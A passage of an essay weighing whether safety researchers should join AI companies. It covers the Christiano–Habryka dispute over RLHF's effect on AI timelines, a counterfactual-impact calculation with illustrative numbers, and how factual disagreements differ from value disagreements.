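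Their estimates differed less than their rhetoric did. Habryka had in mind total AI investment of $200–500 billion a year, so $10 billion was an increase of 2–5%, a figure Christiano readily accepted. Christiano guessed that not releasing ChatGPT would have delayed powerful AI by one to four weeks. Habryka guessed eight to sixteen weeks, because he thought the new money would go more directly into building general AI. He attributed at least half of ChatGPT's effect to RLHF, or at least four to eight weeks, which is perhaps ten times the few days that Christiano attributed to his own work. Part of that difference arises because Habryka's figure covers the whole technique, while Christiano's covers only his own contribution to it.

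Christiano and Habryka also disagreed about whether anyone else would have done the RLHF work. Christiano pointed to John Schulman, whose team he believed had built ChatGPT, and said Schulman would have tried RLHF or something equally good. Habryka answered that Schulman himself cared about safety. He knew of no company focused on capabilities that had set up its own RLHF system, except Anthropic, where some of the staff had come from the same group.

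A few weeks later, Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which called itself Sydney, became notorious for hostile answers. One commenter argued that Microsoft had apparently trained it without RLHF, and that the result was commercially unviable. If so, imitation was a much poorer substitute for RLHF than Christiano had thought. But the commenter was an outsider guessing at how Sydney was trained, and the chatbot differed from ChatGPT in other ways, such as its connection to a search engine.

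Christiano's defence has a weakness regardless of these figures. If others would soon have developed RLHF, his team brought forward its harms and benefits by the same amount of time. The benefit is then mainly an earlier start on the harder problems. Christiano conceded that this start was worth less than he had hoped, because the follow-up methods needed models about a hundred times larger than he had expected. In the meantime, researchers could have worked on something that suited small models. He also thought critics would have a better case against safety-minded people helping to train language models at all than against RLHF in particular.

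80,000 Hours guesses that much alignment research still reduces risk overall, even when it speeds up AI, but notes that people disagree strongly about which research does. Christiano himself says that improving RLHF is not automatically alignment work. He would want a reason to think that a project addresses an important failure, such as a model not giving users information it has. A candidate can apply this test to a job offer. A job improving a chatbot's ordinary answers would probably exist even at a company with no interest in safety, so its title alone is not enough reason to take it.

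### A counterfactual sum

The value of taking a job also depends on what would happen otherwise. In an illustration with invented numbers, a researcher would produce 10 units of useful safety work per year in the company post and 6 elsewhere, while the runner-up would produce 8 in the post and 4 elsewhere. The total is 14 units whichever of them takes the post.

10 − 8 + 4 − 6 = 0

The two people together produce 14 whether the researcher accepts the job (10 + 4) or declines it (8 + 6). Accepting therefore improves the company's safety team but doesn't increase the field's total output.

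| What changes | Sum | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 10 − 8 + 4 − 6 | 0 |
| The researcher would produce only 5 elsewhere | 10 − 8 + 4 − 5 | +1 |
| The researcher would produce 7 elsewhere | 10 − 8 + 4 − 7 | −1 |
| The runner-up leaves safety work | 10 − 8 + 0 − 6 | −4 |
| Without the researcher, the post stays empty | 10 − 6 | +4 |

Changing the researcher's output elsewhere from 5 to 7 turns a gain into a loss, and nobody can estimate that output so precisely. It also varies a lot from person to person. According to Qureshi (2026), Todd says METR has about 30 potentially valuable projects and enough staff for one or two a quarter, so it would need roughly four to seven years to finish them. The estimate should be high for someone who could lead one of those projects and low for a recent graduate whom no nonprofit has time to supervise.

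Harm from spillover must be subtracted from the result, but only if it would not have happened had the candidate declined the job. If the job does 2 units of harm whoever holds it, the runner-up would have done the same harm, so the total stays at 0. If the post would otherwise have stayed empty, all the harm counts, and the total falls from +4 to +2. With 5 units of harm, it falls to −1.

80,000 Hours distrusts one common use of this reasoning, the claim that taking a harmful job does no extra harm because somebody else would take it. Companies usually offer a job to the candidate they expect to do it best, so the runner-up would probably have done the harmful work less well. High pay and fast hiring also suggest that the companies are short of talent, in which case an extra candidate adds to the total work done. This makes the last row of the table more realistic for senior posts than for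 junior ones, which attract many applicants.

A person estimating the net value of taking a safety job usually has a financial interest in the answer, and a small bias is enough to change the estimate's sign. A friend with no stake in the decision might make a better estimate. Outsiders can rarely check the result, because the most important input is often private. Carlsmith wrote that much of his uncertainty was about whether he could do more valuable work elsewhere, and chose not to explain his thinking on that point.

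### Disagreements about facts and about values

Some of these disputes are factual and would end if everyone had the right data. They include how many weeks RLHF took off the path to powerful AI, whether competition from Anthropic made OpenAI and Google move faster, and whether worried employees change decisions. Answering the RLHF question requires knowing what other companies would have done. Surveys that asked people for their views before they joined a company and again two years later could show how far the job changes beliefs, especially if the surveys also followed people who had turned down similar offers.

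Other disagreements would remain whatever RLHF's effects turned out to be. Suppose two researchers agree that taking a job would do slightly more good than harm after accounting for spillover, but that the company as a whole does more harm than good. One may accept the job for its small benefit, while the other may refuse to work for such a company at all. Carlsmith is closer to the first view, since he does not treat an employer's overall effect as decisive. 80,000 Hours sees a strong common-sense case for refusing harmful work even if someone else would do it, and notes that some people reject any contribution to faster AI until there is a plan to make it safe.

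How much risk is acceptable, and who may impose it, are also questions of value. Carlsmith does not think the benefits of superintelligence justify building it with present knowledge, and he believes no private company should be able to put everyone alive at such risk. He thinks a wiser world would enforce that rule on every company, but he works for one of these companies because he doesn't think the rule obliges it to shut down alone while the others are free to continue. Someone could share all his forecasts and still find this position unacceptable.

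Trust in rivals is harder to classify as a factual or a moral issue. Whether OpenAI's leaders would keep an agreement is a matter of fact, but Zarkesh argues that people at Anthropic have a moral stake in the answer, because their own work would be harder to justify if they would. OpenAI's staff presumably have a similar reason to doubt Anthropic.

Carlsmith thinks a time may come when Anthropic should drop out of the race, and wishes he were more confident that it would. A reader asked him what would show that the time had come, which he does not specify in the post. Before joining, researchers with the same worry could write down their own conditions for leaving, while they have no unvested shares to lose.
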